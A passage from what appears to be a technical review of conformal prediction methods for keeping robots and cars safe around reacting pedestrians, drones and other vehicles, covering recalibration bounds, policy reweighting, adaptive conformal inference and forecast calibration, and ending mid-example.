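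The paper's simulation shows how loose the bound can become. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 metres per second, and the approaching car adds a push of at most 1 metre per second away from it. An encounter lasts 50 steps of 0.1 seconds each. If the two always stay at least 0.8 metres apart, the formula gives a β of about 190. The bound then allows a change of 0.1 metres per second in the car's velocity to move the pedestrian by up to 19 metres. Two versions of the same walk can't actually end up more than 10 metres apart, because the push can't exceed 1 metre per second in either of them.

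The paper acknowledges that the bound can be far too conservative and proposes estimating the constants instead. Engineers compute plans and pedestrian paths for a grid of radii and take the steepest change between any two. Under some assumptions about how densely the grid covers the possible cases, this gives a valid upper bound with a stated confidence, and the chance that the estimate is wrong is added to the 5%. Engineers can also do without L. They run the planner for each candidate radius, measure how much the new route differs from the old one, and keep the smallest radius that passes. This takes many more planner runs.

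### A car and a pedestrian, then six quadcopters

The car simulation used a predictor designed to ignore the pedestrian's reaction. With the rule above, the radius fell from its wide starting value to about 0.78 metres, the car's route became more efficient, and coverage stayed at or above 90% throughout.

Naive recalibration, which sets r′ = q, did much worse. Its coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had settled. Margins based on a single calibration ended up at about 0.54 metres, with coverage also near zero. Coverage probably collapsed, instead of slipping to 70% or 80%, because the simulated pedestrians were very alike. The random part of their movement had a standard deviation of only about 11 centimetres in each direction over the whole walk, so a tube that was too narrow for one of them was too narrow for almost all. A miss in this simulation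 wasn't necessarily dangerous, though, because the reaction moved pedestrians away from the car.

In the second simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others, which followed policies learned by trial and error. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one episode and to 1.02 after five. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal. But no rule led to any collisions, including naive recalibration and the fixed margins of about 1.31 metres. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters' training, which penalised collisions and took place among vehicles that also avoided them. The study therefore shows that the rule can remove an excessive margin, but it can't show that the extra allowance prevented any collisions.

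In both simulations the ego agent planned around the predicted positions and did not correct its route when the others strayed from them. A real car responds to the pedestrian, so the pedestrian's movements also affect the controls, which makes the analysis harder. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same condition on the radius to controllers that use feedback. It uses a control barrier function, a function of the system's state that is positive while the state is safe. If the controller keeps this function from falling too fast, with a margin of at least q + M for errors, the system stays in the safe set for the whole episode with the stated probability.

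### Does the margin settle?

The guarantee for the next episode holds whether or not the margin ever settles, which is its main advantage over guarantees that hold only at equilibrium. Engineers would still like the margin to settle, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that it does only if κ is below 1/3. Let r* be the radius that exactly matches the errors it causes. A step that widens the margin can multiply the distance from r* by as much as 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only when κ < 1/3.

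The quadcopter study used κ = 0.6, for which the factor is 3, so the theorem doesn't explain why the radius settled. The formula for shrinking steps offers an explanation, because its factor, 2κ/(1 + κ), is 0.75 at κ = 0.6. If the radius starts above r* and the engineers know q exactly, every step is a shrinking step and none goes past r*, so the distance falls by at least a quarter per episode. With real data q fluctuates, and an unusually high value can trigger a widening step, which isn't guaranteed to reduce the distance. The paper also doesn't derive the value 0.6, and if the true κ was higher, even the guarantee for a single episode would not follow.

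### Teams of robots

Cherenson and Panagou extend the method to teams in which several margins change at once. Each class of robot, such as ground vehicles or drones, has its own margin, but a ground vehicle that keeps more distance also changes what the drones do. The condition for each class therefore uses the combined change in all margins. If no set of margins satisfies every condition, the team returns to its wide initial margins.

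Robots on the same mission affect one another, so their errors are not independent. Cherenson and Panagou therefore count each mission as one data point per class. If one of five drones on a mission is allowed to fail, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five drones' errors. A margin above this score means at least four drones stayed within their bounds.

In the first study, six drones of two types shared the weight of a load, and each drone's margin covered the gap between its intended and actual force. The engineers could derive κ because they had written the controllers and knew limits on the disturbances. It was 0.106 for light drones and 0.324 for heavy ones, and the measured values never exceeded these limits in tests that repeated the same mission with different margins. After five rounds of 500 missions, coverage was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy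 ones, against a target of 90%. With margins, the largest position errors averaged 7.7 centimetres, compared with 10.5 without them, but the typical error was slightly larger.

The second study is a better test of the allowance for reactions. Teams of three ground vehicles and three drones moved in formation around obstacles. With the full method, coverage stayed above 90% for both the vehicles and the drones. When Cherenson and Panagou set κ to zero, coverage fell below the target and more robots hit obstacles after the first update. When each robot allowed only for changes in its own margin, coverage for the drones also fell below the target after the fifth round. A third study, in which robots tracked a moving target, gave similar results.

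In these last two studies, κ was between 1.6 and 11.6, and the paper gives them without a derivation. Values above 1 restrict the method severely. For a single class with κ = 10, the margin moves only one eleventh of the way towards q in each round, so nearly 40% of the original excess remains after ten rounds, even if q stays the same. And if a margin turns out to be too narrow, no small increase can satisfy the condition, and the team has to go back to its initial margins.

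All of these robots belonged to one team, whose designers could inspect every controller. A car maker usually can't inspect another company's driving software, so it would have to estimate κ from the outside.

### Measuring a shift instead of bounding it

For drift, engineers can replace the bound on reactions with a measurement, as Rahaman and colleagues did in their corridor tests. They used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate artificial prediction errors that matched the other agents' sideways speed, and the planner calibrated on these errors. They trained the diffusion model on five of the ten altered environments and used the other five to test whether it also worked in environments it wasn't trained on.

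The artificial errors alone did not keep a planner safe if it never revised its route. The successful planners also added an estimate of the distance between the artificial errors and the real ones. This distance was the largest change needed to turn one set of errors into the other when they are paired to make that change as small as possible, so it serves the same purpose as M.

The method covers new conditions but not an untried policy, because the planner measures the sideways speed before it carries out its plan, and agents that react to the plan will change their behaviour afterwards. Rahaman and colleagues leave such reactions to future work.

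### Giving more weight to the relevant encounters

An engineer who doesn't know how strongly pedestrians react can still use old records, as long as the old policy sometimes did what the new one will do often. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, weights each past case by its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones.

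Suppose the car used to pass pedestrians slowly in 80% of encounters and briskly in 20%, choosing at random. Under the new policy it will pass slowly in 40% and briskly in 60%. The engineers have 20 recorded encounters:

| Driving style | Encounters | Old share | New share | Weight of each | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 16 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | all below 0.5 m |
| Brisk | 4 | 20% | 60% | 3 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 m |

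If they tolerate 20% misses, ordinary conformal prediction sets the radius at the 17th smallest error, 0.6 metres. This radius works for the old policy. Under the new policy, it would cover the slow encounters but only about a quarter of the brisk ones, or roughly 55% of all encounters.

In the weighted version, the slow encounters have a total weight of 8 and the brisk ones 12. The engineers give the next encounter a weight of 3, the larger of the two possible values, and treat its error as infinite because they don't know it yet. The total is 23, and 80% of that is 18.4. Adding up the weights in order, starting from the smallest error, gives 8 after all the slow encounters, then 11, 14, 17 and 20. The sum passes 18.4 at the largest known error, so the radius is 1.2 metres.

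If the engineers tolerated only 10% misses, they would need a weight of 20.7. The recorded encounters have a total weight of 20, so the radius would be infinite. The method cannot support a stricter guarantee because only four encounters show what happens when the car passes briskly.

### Why the other agents drop out of the calculation

The weights in this example depend only on the car's own choices. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) shows why this also works for longer interactions. The probability of an encounter is a product over its time steps. At each step, one factor is the probability of the ego agent's action in that situation, and the others describe how everyone moves and reacts. If the other agents respond to a given situation in the same way as before, these other factors are the same under both policies and cancel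 in the ratio. The weight is then the product of the new policy's action probabilities divided by the product of the old policy's.

The engineers know both policies, so they can calculate this ratio exactly without modelling the pedestrians or bounding how strongly they react. The method works even if pedestrians react very strongly to a brisk car, as long as the records contain enough brisk encounters to show that reaction.

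However, the old policy must have given some probability to everything that the new one might do. Many planners always choose the same action in the same situation, so their records don't show what would happen after a different one. The ratio between the two policies' probabilities can also grow quickly with the number of steps. If every action in an encounter is 1.5 times as likely under the new policy, the encounter's weight after 12 steps is about 130, and a few such encounters can largely determine the result.

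The weight of the next encounter depends on how it will unfold, so Kuipers and colleagues use the largest weight among the outcomes in the prediction set, as in the example above. They find this weight by simulating the new policy with a learned model of the other agents. If the search misses it, the set may be too small.

The test of the method used three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. One agent's policy was changed so that it moved down more often. Ordinary calibration lost up to 20 percentage points of coverage. The weighted method kept the intended 95% coverage until the extra probability of moving down reached 0.2. It then fell short too, though by much less, because the search had underestimated the largest weight. For some larger changes, up to 6.6% of the prediction sets were infinite.

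Their second test was a simulated race between three cars. With the largest reported change in the ego car's policy, coverage was 93.0% under ordinary calibration and 95.5% with weights. The two opponents followed fixed racing lines, so this test provides little evidence about reactions. Kuipers and colleagues add that the guarantee can become trivial under larger changes, but they left those results out for lack of space.

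### Using the same data to choose the policy

So far, the engineers have chosen the new policy before calculating its margin. In practice they would like to compare many policies and deploy the best one that looks safe, but this introduces a bias. If they estimate the risk of a hundred candidates from the same records, some will look safer than they are just by chance, and those are the ones most likely to pass.

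Research outside robotics has addressed this problem in stages. In 2022, Fannjiang and colleagues described the underlying problem, which they called feedback covariate shift. It arises when an algorithm uses earlier measurements to propose new designs, such as proteins, so that the new cases depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), by Prinster and co-authors, generalised the weights. Each case is weighted by the probability that it arrived last, given the unordered set of all cases, old and new. These weights are correct for any data distribution, and under exchangeability they are all equal.

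The title of that paper is accurate, but engineers can't always compute a guarantee that exists. Computing the exact weights requires a sum over every order in which the cases could have arrived, and 21 cases have about 5 × 10¹⁹ orders. The engineers must also know how probable each order was, at least up to factors that cancel.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to choose a policy. Its method starts with a safe policy and an ambitious one, and limits how much more likely any action may become than under the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy passes briskly 10% of the time and the ambitious one 60%. A limit of 2 first caps brisk passes at 20%, twice the safe policy's share, and leaves slow passes at the ambitious policy's 40%. Rescaling these shares to add up to 100% gives a mixed policy that passes briskly a third of the time. The method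 begins with a very low limit, which almost reproduces the safe policy, and raises it until any further increase would push the estimated risk above the tolerated level.

The expected loss then stays within that level plus a small term, which depends on how much the chosen limit would change if one calibration case were different. The exact weights still take too much computation, so the experiments use approximations. In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences for a simulated problem based on molecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon unusable. The method kept this share near the chosen level, and moderate control led to slightly better designs, probably because fewer trials were wasted.

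Molecules are an easy case because their properties don't change when a laboratory adopts a new search strategy. Prinster and colleagues state the corresponding assumption, that the environment is stationary, in a footnote. Pedestrians with a fixed reaction rule can satisfy it if they respond only to what the car does in front of them. But pedestrians who step out because this make of car has a reputation for braking are responding to the policy as a whole. The factors for their behavior don't cancel, because they would react differently to the same slow approach under the new policy.

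### If the other agent is retrained

None of the experiments above tested what happens when other agents change their reaction rule between episodes. The simulated pedestrian followed one formula throughout, the other quadcopters kept the same learned policies, and the robot teams kept the same controllers. But another company might well update its driving software between episodes.

Suppose that in the earlier example, where the car's radius went from 2 to 1.04 metres, the other agent is now a car with such software. For simplicity, we assume the errors in the old episode are spread evenly between 0 and 0.89 metres, so 90% are below q = 0.8. Before the next episode, the other company retrains its software, and every error grows by 0.3 metres. The table shows how many errors stay within the new radius.

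| What happens before the next episode | Range of errors | Coverage at 1.04 m |
|---|---|---|
| Largest allowed reaction, no retraining | 0.24–1.13 m | 90% |
| Retraining, but no reaction to the new radius | 0.30–1.19 m | 83% |
| Retraining and the largest allowed reaction | 0.54–1.43 m | 56% |

The first row is the worst case the method allows for, and coverage there is exactly as promised. The guarantee fails in the other two rows, even though κ was correct for the software the engineers had observed. The proof compares two encounters that start from the same state and differ only in the ego agent's controls. If the other agent's software has changed in the meantime, the encounters also differ in that software from the start.

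The update would have done no harm with the old radius of 2 metres, because even errors of 1.43 metres would have stayed within it. The calibration removed that extra margin, which had looked unnecessary.

The engineers can correct the radius after the next episode. In the worst case they find q = 1.34, and the rule gives a new radius of (1.34 − 0.26)/0.75 = 1.44 metres. But by then the car has driven an episode with 56% coverage, against a documented coverage of 90%. If the other company issues another update of the same size before the following episode, coverage can drop to 56% again, because the new radius has no safety margin either.

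The method could be extended to cover updates of limited size. If retraining can add at most ρ metres to any error, the condition becomes r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r| + ρ. With ρ = 0.3, the radius in the example shrinks only to 1.28 metres, which is enough even in the worst case. But the car maker can't learn ρ from its own records, since a series of small updates doesn't rule out a large one. The other company would have to promise a limit and be able to keep it. Otherwise the car maker has to fall back on physical limits and use worst-case reachable sets, which contain every position the other car could reach.

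Reweighting fails for a different reason. Suppose an update adds 0.3 metres to the errors in brisk encounters from the earlier table, making them 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 metres. The engineers still calculate weights of 0.5 and 3, because these depend only on their own car, and still choose a radius of 1.2 metres. That radius now covers about half of the brisk encounters, so overall coverage is roughly 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, but the calculation still gives the stated 80%.

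The correct weights would include the probability of the other car's behaviour under its new software, divided by the probability under the old. The other company might be able to calculate this ratio if both versions choose their actions at random with known probabilities. But if the new software performs a manoeuvre that the old version never did, the records contain no example of it, and no weights can correct for that.

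## What do online methods promise when other agents may change in any way?

The methods so far calculate a margin from a batch of encounters and then rely on the other agents keeping the same reaction rule until the next calculation. Online methods instead adjust the margin after every encounter, widening it after a miss and narrowing it a little after a hit. For the best-known of these methods, the share of misses provably approaches the tolerated rate whatever the other agents do, even if they learn, receive new software or work against the ego agent. But this guarantee applies only to the long-run share of misses, and an opponent may be able to choose the encounters in which they occur.

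### Adaptive conformal inference

The method is adaptive conformal inference (ACI), from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* by Gibbs and Candès (2021). With a tolerated miss rate α of 10%, ordinary conformal prediction sets the car's radius at roughly the 90th percentile of the recorded errors. ACI replaces the fixed 10% with a working level α_t that changes from round to round, and sets the radius so that a share 1 − α_t of the recent errors lies below it. After each round it updates the level:

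α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is a step size. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005. A miss then lowers the working level by 0.0045, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. After ten misses in a row, a level that started at 0.1 is down to 0.055, so the radius is at the 94.5th percentile. The level stays where it is, on average, if one round in ten is a miss.

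The proof depends on two extreme cases that are useless for driving. If the level falls below 0, the radius becomes infinite and the next round can't be a miss. If it rises above 1, the prediction set is empty and the next round must be a miss.

Gibbs and Candès used ACI to predict the volatility of share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, prediction sets with a fixed level failed badly for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, while ACI's coverage over two-year windows differed from 90% by no more than random variation would explain. Share prices don't react to a researcher's forecast, so this tested how ACI handles drift.

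### Why the proof holds against an adversary

Once the level is below zero, the next round is a hit and the level rises again. It can therefore never fall below −γ, and for the same reason it can never rise above 1 + γ. Now add up the updates for rounds 1 to T. All the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

number of misses − αT = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ.

The left side is the number of misses in excess of the tolerated number. The right side can't grow with T, because both levels lie within fixed limits. Dividing by T gives the theorem:

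|miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT).

The argument doesn't depend on why a miss occurred. The other agent may know the car's software and its next radius, and choose its movements accordingly. The argument also holds when the radius itself influences behaviour, because ACI counts misses in the encounters that result from that radius. Engineers therefore don't need a bound on the reaction, such as κ, or an assurance that the reaction rule will stay the same.

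The guarantee takes effect slowly, however. With a starting level of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, the right side of the theorem is 181/T. The average miss rate can therefore differ from the target by up to 0.181 after 1,000 rounds, and the bound takes 18,100 rounds to fall to 0.01. Only an excess of misses matters for safety, and the bound on that excess is tighter. Because the level starts 0.1 above zero, the excess is never more than (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005 = 21 misses. The miss rate is therefore at most 12.1% after 1,000 rounds, and at most one percentage point above the target after 2,100.

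A larger step strengthens the bound but makes the radius fluctuate more. With γ = 0.05, the excess is at most three misses, but three misses at the start are enough to make the radius infinite. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have recently worked best.

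### Catching up with a software update

A common variant of ACI changes the radius directly, adding η(err_t − α) after each round. With η = 5 centimetres and α = 0.1, a miss widens the radius by 4.5 centimetres and a hit narrows it by 0.5 centimetres.

This variant would have helped in the earlier example, where coverage fell to 56% after another company retrained its driving software. If the engineers recalibrate only after 1,000 encounters, about 440 of those encounters are misses, 340 more than they tolerated. The online variant has to widen the radius from 1.04 to 1.34 metres to restore 90% coverage. By the same cancellation as in the proof, each excess miss adds 5 centimetres, so the 30-centimetre increase takes about six excess misses. If the other car doesn't react to the wider radius, the remaining gap to 1.34 metres halves about every twelve encounters.

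The engineers don't need to know how large the update will be, or even that one has happened. This is an advantage over all the methods in the previous section.

### What the average hides

Suppose the car meets another company's vehicles 1,000 times and passes close to them in every tenth encounter. The other vehicles drive almost exactly as predicted in the 900 distant encounters but swerve out of the tube in the 100 close ones. Long-run coverage is 90%, as promised, but coverage is zero in the close encounters, where the margin matters.

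ACI doesn't correct this, because nine hits raise the working level by 0.0045 and the tenth round lowers it by the same amount. Nine tenths of the recent errors are small, so the radius stays small. The other company's software could produce this pattern without using any information about how ACI works.

Checking coverage over shorter periods doesn't help here either. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, warn that overall coverage can hide misses that cluster in time, so they also report the largest deviation from the target in any 100 or 250 consecutive rounds. That is a sensible check for a sudden change in behaviour, but it would not trigger an alarm in this example, because every stretch of 100 rounds contains exactly ten misses.

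An opponent can also save up misses. Suppose it follows its predicted path so closely for about 1,800 rounds that ACI records no miss at all. The working level rises from 0.1 almost to 1, and the radius shrinks to about the smallest recent error. The opponent can then cause more than 220 misses in a row before the level drops below zero. The miss rate over the whole period is about 11%, which is within the bound. (This is a worst case, since the opponent needs very fine control over its own prediction errors.)

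The variant that directly changes the radius limits such runs. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound for every window of time, including windows that begin after a long quiet period. If B is the largest possible error and η is the step size, the excess in any window is at most (B + η)/η misses. When η is a tenth of B, that is 11 misses, so an opponent can cause at most twelve misses in a row.

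Engineers could also run a separate copy of ACI for close encounters. The miss rate within those encounters would then approach 10%, but the excess of up to 21 misses would apply to this much shorter sequence, so as many as 31 of the first 100 close encounters could be misses. The software would have to classify each encounter as close or not before it begins. An opponent could still concentrate the misses in situations the engineers had not separated out, such as close encounters on a wet road.

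*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) presents an update that responds both to misses and to how costly each safety-constraint violation is. It controls the long-run averages of both misses and cost. Because severe violations count for more, harmless rounds offset them less easily. But the method still controls cost only on average, and according to the paper, a series of severe violations can push a system out of control faster than ordinary ACI adapts.

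### What a planner does with an infinite set

When the radius is infinite, no route keeps the required distance. At the settings above, this lasts for at most nine rounds at a time, but the car still has to do something in those rounds. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which a robot that used ACI stopped in this situation, and pedestrians sometimes ran into it. The pedestrians were recordings from a university campus with a virtual robot added, so they couldn't have walked around it, but the test shows that an infinite prediction set doesn't guarantee a safe action. ACI counts the prediction for such a round as correct even if a pedestrian runs into the robot.

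*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the infinite radius with the largest error physically possible, given how fast an obstacle can accelerate in one time step. If that limit is correct, the finite set can't miss either. In practice, the method also keeps the working level between 0 and 1. A negative level is a record of misses that the method still has to make up for, so resetting it to zero can erase part of that record.

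A cap based on old data is riskier. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses ACI in a safety filter built on a learned world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation will develop. It limits the radius to a high percentile of the errors from earlier calibration runs. The cap keeps the filter from planning for absurd possibilities, but if behaviour changes enough, errors can exceed the cap in every round. ACI then can't widen the set, and the proof for arbitrary behaviour no longer applies to it.

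### The price on stable data

An online method also has a drawback when the other agents haven't changed. With a constant step, the radius moves after every round, so its true coverage keeps fluctuating around 90% as data accumulates, whereas the coverage of split conformal prediction would stabilize.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, calculate how much of this cost is unavoidable. They require that after T rounds, for any behaviour whatsoever, the miss rate lies within κT^(−β) of the target. A larger β means that the average must approach the target faster, and ACI with a constant step achieves β = 1. They then add up, over T rounds of stable data, how far the true coverage in each round is from the target. The best total that any method can guarantee is of the order

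T^max(1/2, β).

The requirement doesn't worsen this rate for β up to 1/2, because a method that has to learn the distribution from data already accumulates an error of order √T. Above 1/2, the long-run requirement determines the rate, and tightening it makes individual rounds less accurate.

This is because the number of misses varies by chance even for a perfect method. A method with exactly 90% coverage in every round averages 1,000 misses over 10,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of 30. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the requirement allows a deviation of about 315 misses, which practically never happens by chance. With β = 0.7, it allows fewer than eight, so a method has to depart from the correct radius repeatedly to stay within the limit.

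Gui and colleagues achieve the best possible rate with a simple correction to split conformal prediction. Their method uses the ordinary prediction set unless the next outcome could break the limit. It returns the set of all outcomes if one more miss would break the limit, and the empty set if one more hit would. ACI with shrinking steps is less efficient, with total error of order T^((1+β)/2), and it did worse in all three settings they simulated over 250,000 rounds.

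A car shouldn't give up its margin because it has had too few misses lately. Gui and colleagues extend their result to separate limits for too many and too few misses, and the rate then depends on the looser of the two. Engineers can therefore keep the √T rate if they set a strict limit only on too many misses.

Some newer methods give up part of the long-run guarantee to get steadier intervals. *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting* (Du, Luo and Aickelin, 2026) dampens ACI's swings by pulling the threshold towards a percentile of recent errors. The resulting intervals were narrower and coverage stayed near the target in most tests. But the worst-case bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as the number of rounds grows, so it doesn't guarantee that the miss rate ever reaches the target.

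### Feedback that arrives late

The proof assumes that each prediction is scored before the next one is made. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds can't check whether the radius was wide enough until those two seconds have passed, and it makes many more predictions in the meantime.

El Halabi and Brandt analyse a version of ACI in which the outcome arrives τ steps late. If τ is 5, the result of round 1 determines the level for round 6, the result of round 6 determines the level for round 11, and so on. The delayed method is therefore five ordinary copies of ACI run in rotation. Each copy has its own error bound, and the bound for the delayed method as a whole is τ times as large.

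For a car that makes ten predictions a second, each two seconds ahead, τ is 20. With the same starting level and step as before, the bound becomes 3,620/T. It falls to 0.01 after 362,000 predictions, or ten hours of encounters. In the worst case, an opponent can make the first 460 predictions miss, since each of the 20 copies can miss 23 times before its radius becomes infinite. That is 46 seconds, longer than most encounters with a pedestrian.

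How much a delay matters depends on how long old information stays useful. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the memory of the process, the time over which the dependence between errors fades. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.95, the memory is 19.5 steps, and after a delay of 20 steps the correlation falls to 0.36. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when errors followed this simple pattern. It was a weaker guide when large errors came in bursts or when the process switched between regimes, which is closer to what a software update would do.

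*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also handles delays by having copies take turns, in a setting where the learner sees only the outcomes it requests. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) staggers updates to cover a whole prediction horizon instead of a single step, for a controller that is still learning how its own system moves. Its safety guarantee also holds only in the long run.

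Some outcomes are never observed, for instance because the pedestrian disappears behind a lorry. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that existing conformal methods for delayed feedback don't account for limits on how many pending outcomes a system can track. If a car's software counted every lost outcome as a hit, the theorem would limit only the misses that the car detected.

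### From coverage to control

Dixit and colleagues add ACI to a planner like that of Lindemann and colleagues. They aim to keep the probability of safety above 1 − δ at every moment, but they prove only that its average over time is at least 1 − δ, minus a term that shrinks to zero in the long run. With δ = 5%, the planner could be unsafe for three seconds of every minute and still meet this average. Their theorem also covers only predictions one step ahead and assumes that the planner always finds a route.

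Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone that had to dodge a thrown frisbee. When their planner found a solution, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of cases at δ = 2.5% and in all cases at δ = 5%. The planner found a solution 84% and 81% of the time, respectively, less often than the two methods they compared it with. They attribute this to sudden changes in the size of the prediction sets when the step was too large. Because a frisbee doesn't react to the drone, the experiment tested adaptation to poor predictions, not to another agent's response.

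Planners could find routes more easily if the sets were smaller. Tumu, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *AdaptNC*, point out that most online methods adjust the threshold but not the nonconformity score. If pedestrians become unpredictable only sideways, for example, a circular margin has to grow in every direction. AdaptNC adapts both the score and the threshold, which addresses the wasted space but not when misses occur.

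Lekeufack and colleagues leave out the prediction set altogether. Their conformal controller has a single setting λ, which determines how boldly the robot acts. After each step it observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t).

A loss above the target ε makes the robot more cautious. The average loss after t steps is then at most

ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K)/t,

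where λ_safe and K come from an assumption that the controller is "eventually safe". This means that if the robot stays at least as cautious as λ_safe for K steps, its average loss over those steps is low enough, whatever the others do. K allows for the fact that even a cautious robot can't get out of the way instantly.

The assumption is harmless for prediction sets, because the set of all outcomes always contains the true one, but it is very strong for a physical loss such as a collision. A car boxed in on a motorway may have no setting that keeps it safe for the next K steps if another driver is determined to hit it. For collisions, the theorem needs a fallback that works against every possible behaviour, even though the paper's abstract describes low risk "without any assumptions on the world model whatsoever". Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that such a fallback may not exist and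 that finding one takes domain knowledge.

Even then, the guarantee applies to an average. In the campus test, the controller's target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest pedestrian. The table shows some results for one crowded scene.

| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Smallest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pedestrians | 8.6 s | 4.06 m | 0.16 m | yes |
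| ACI, step 0.01 | 26.7 s | 4.58 m | 0.80 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, step 50 | 20.0 s | 3.30 m | 0.61 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, step 100 | 17.4 s | 3.79 m | 1.14 m | no |
| Conformal controller, step 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.60 m | 1.27 m | no |
| Always cautious | never | 6.29 m | 2.27 m | no |

The controller with a step of 50 comfortably exceeded its target and still collided with someone. The planner that ignored pedestrians had a larger average distance than either conformal controller that avoided a collision. With larger steps, the controller was both safe and faster than ACI. This is a good practical result, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

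*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) applies the same idea to robots that can't communicate and have to predict one another. Each robot uses a control barrier function and tightens or loosens its safety constraint according to past prediction errors. The theorem bounds the average gap between the constraint the robot used and the one it should have used. Huriot and Sibai say that this does not guarantee collision avoidance. In one scene the target for the average loss was −0.1, which should make the constraint stricter than necessary on average. With one choice of parameters the robot achieved −0.099 but was in collision in 23 video frames, compared with 14 when it didn't adapt. These tests had one robot among recorded pedestrians, so they don't show what happens when several robots adapt to one another.

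Huang and colleagues use the radius to decide when a car should switch from a fast driving policy to a safe one. Their theorem again requires eventual safety, and it controls misses by the car's distance predictor, not collisions. They state that the switching rule meets this requirement by design, but that a policy trained to use the radius directly might not.

They tested both on a simulated highway with 50 other cars, where a run ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision. At the speeds used in training, runs lasted 38.7 seconds on average with switching and 33.6 with the fast policy alone. When the car could drive at up to 50 metres per second instead of 30, the averages fell to 34.9 seconds with switching and 13.3 with the fast policy alone, and the policy trained to use the radius averaged 20.1. Even with switching, some runs ended in a collision. The safe policy couldn't stop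 the car, because the simulator's minimum speed was 20 metres per second.

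## Can a forecast stay calibrated when the agent it describes can read it?

Online methods limit how often a prediction set misses, but the misses may all fall in the dangerous encounters. A separate probability for each encounter would be more useful. If the software puts the chance that another car will pull out at 2% now and at 70% in the next encounter, the ego car can drive on now and brake next time. Such forecasts are calibrated if the other car pulls out in 70% of the encounters with a forecast of 70%, and likewise for every other value. (This has nothing to do with the calibration data used in conformal prediction.)

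A forecaster can stay calibrated against any opponent, but only if the opponent has to act before learning the forecast. Even then, the forecasts may be useless for avoiding a collision.

Calibration error is the average gap between each forecast value and the observed frequency, weighted by how often the software forecast that value. Suppose it forecast 20% in 60 encounters, and the other car pulled out in 18 of them, or 30%. It forecast 70% in another 40, and the car pulled out in 28, or 70%. The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the calibration error is 6 points.

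### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian, whose beliefs obey the rules of probability, is certain that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. Suppose that each day a weather forecaster names a temperature that they believe tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. Each forecast already takes all earlier results into account, so by the forecaster's own probabilities the results behave like tosses of a fair coin. The forecaster must therefore consider it practically impossible that, over a long record, 80% of the maxima will exceed the named temperatures.

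Under the general theorem, a critic can choose which days to check, as long as each choice uses only what the forecaster knew when making the forecast. If the critic chooses infinitely many days this way, the difference between the average forecast and the observed frequency on those days converges to zero with probability 1.

But that probability comes from the forecaster's own prior, which may be badly wrong. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane pointed out that a forecaster can be coherent while being sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day.

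Dawid found the theorem troubling because it means that a coherent forecaster has to dismiss even strong evidence of miscalibration. A forecaster who switches from 30% to 20% because it rained on only 20% of the "30%" days contradicts the original prior. A Bayesian predictor in a car can therefore fail without detecting it, since its own probabilities rule out lasting miscalibration. Dawid advised treating one's own prior as tentatively as any other forecasting system and replacing it when it clearly fails, even though this is incoherent. The conflict would disappear if some prior gave calibrated forecasts on every possible sequence, but Dawid thought the existence of such a prior doubtful, though not impossible.

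### A driver who does the opposite

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no fixed rule for calculating forecasts from the past can guarantee calibration. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate the same forecast x and then choose a different true probability. In Oakes's example, this is x + 1/2 when x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x when x is larger. A forecast of 30% makes the event 80% likely, and a forecast of 70% makes it 30% likely. No forecast equals the probability that it brings about. The error can still be small, since a forecast of 51% leads to a true probability of 49%.

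Dawid's reply contained a simpler example in which the error is always large. Applied to traffic, it concerns a driver at a junction who pulls out if the forecast is below 50% and waits otherwise:

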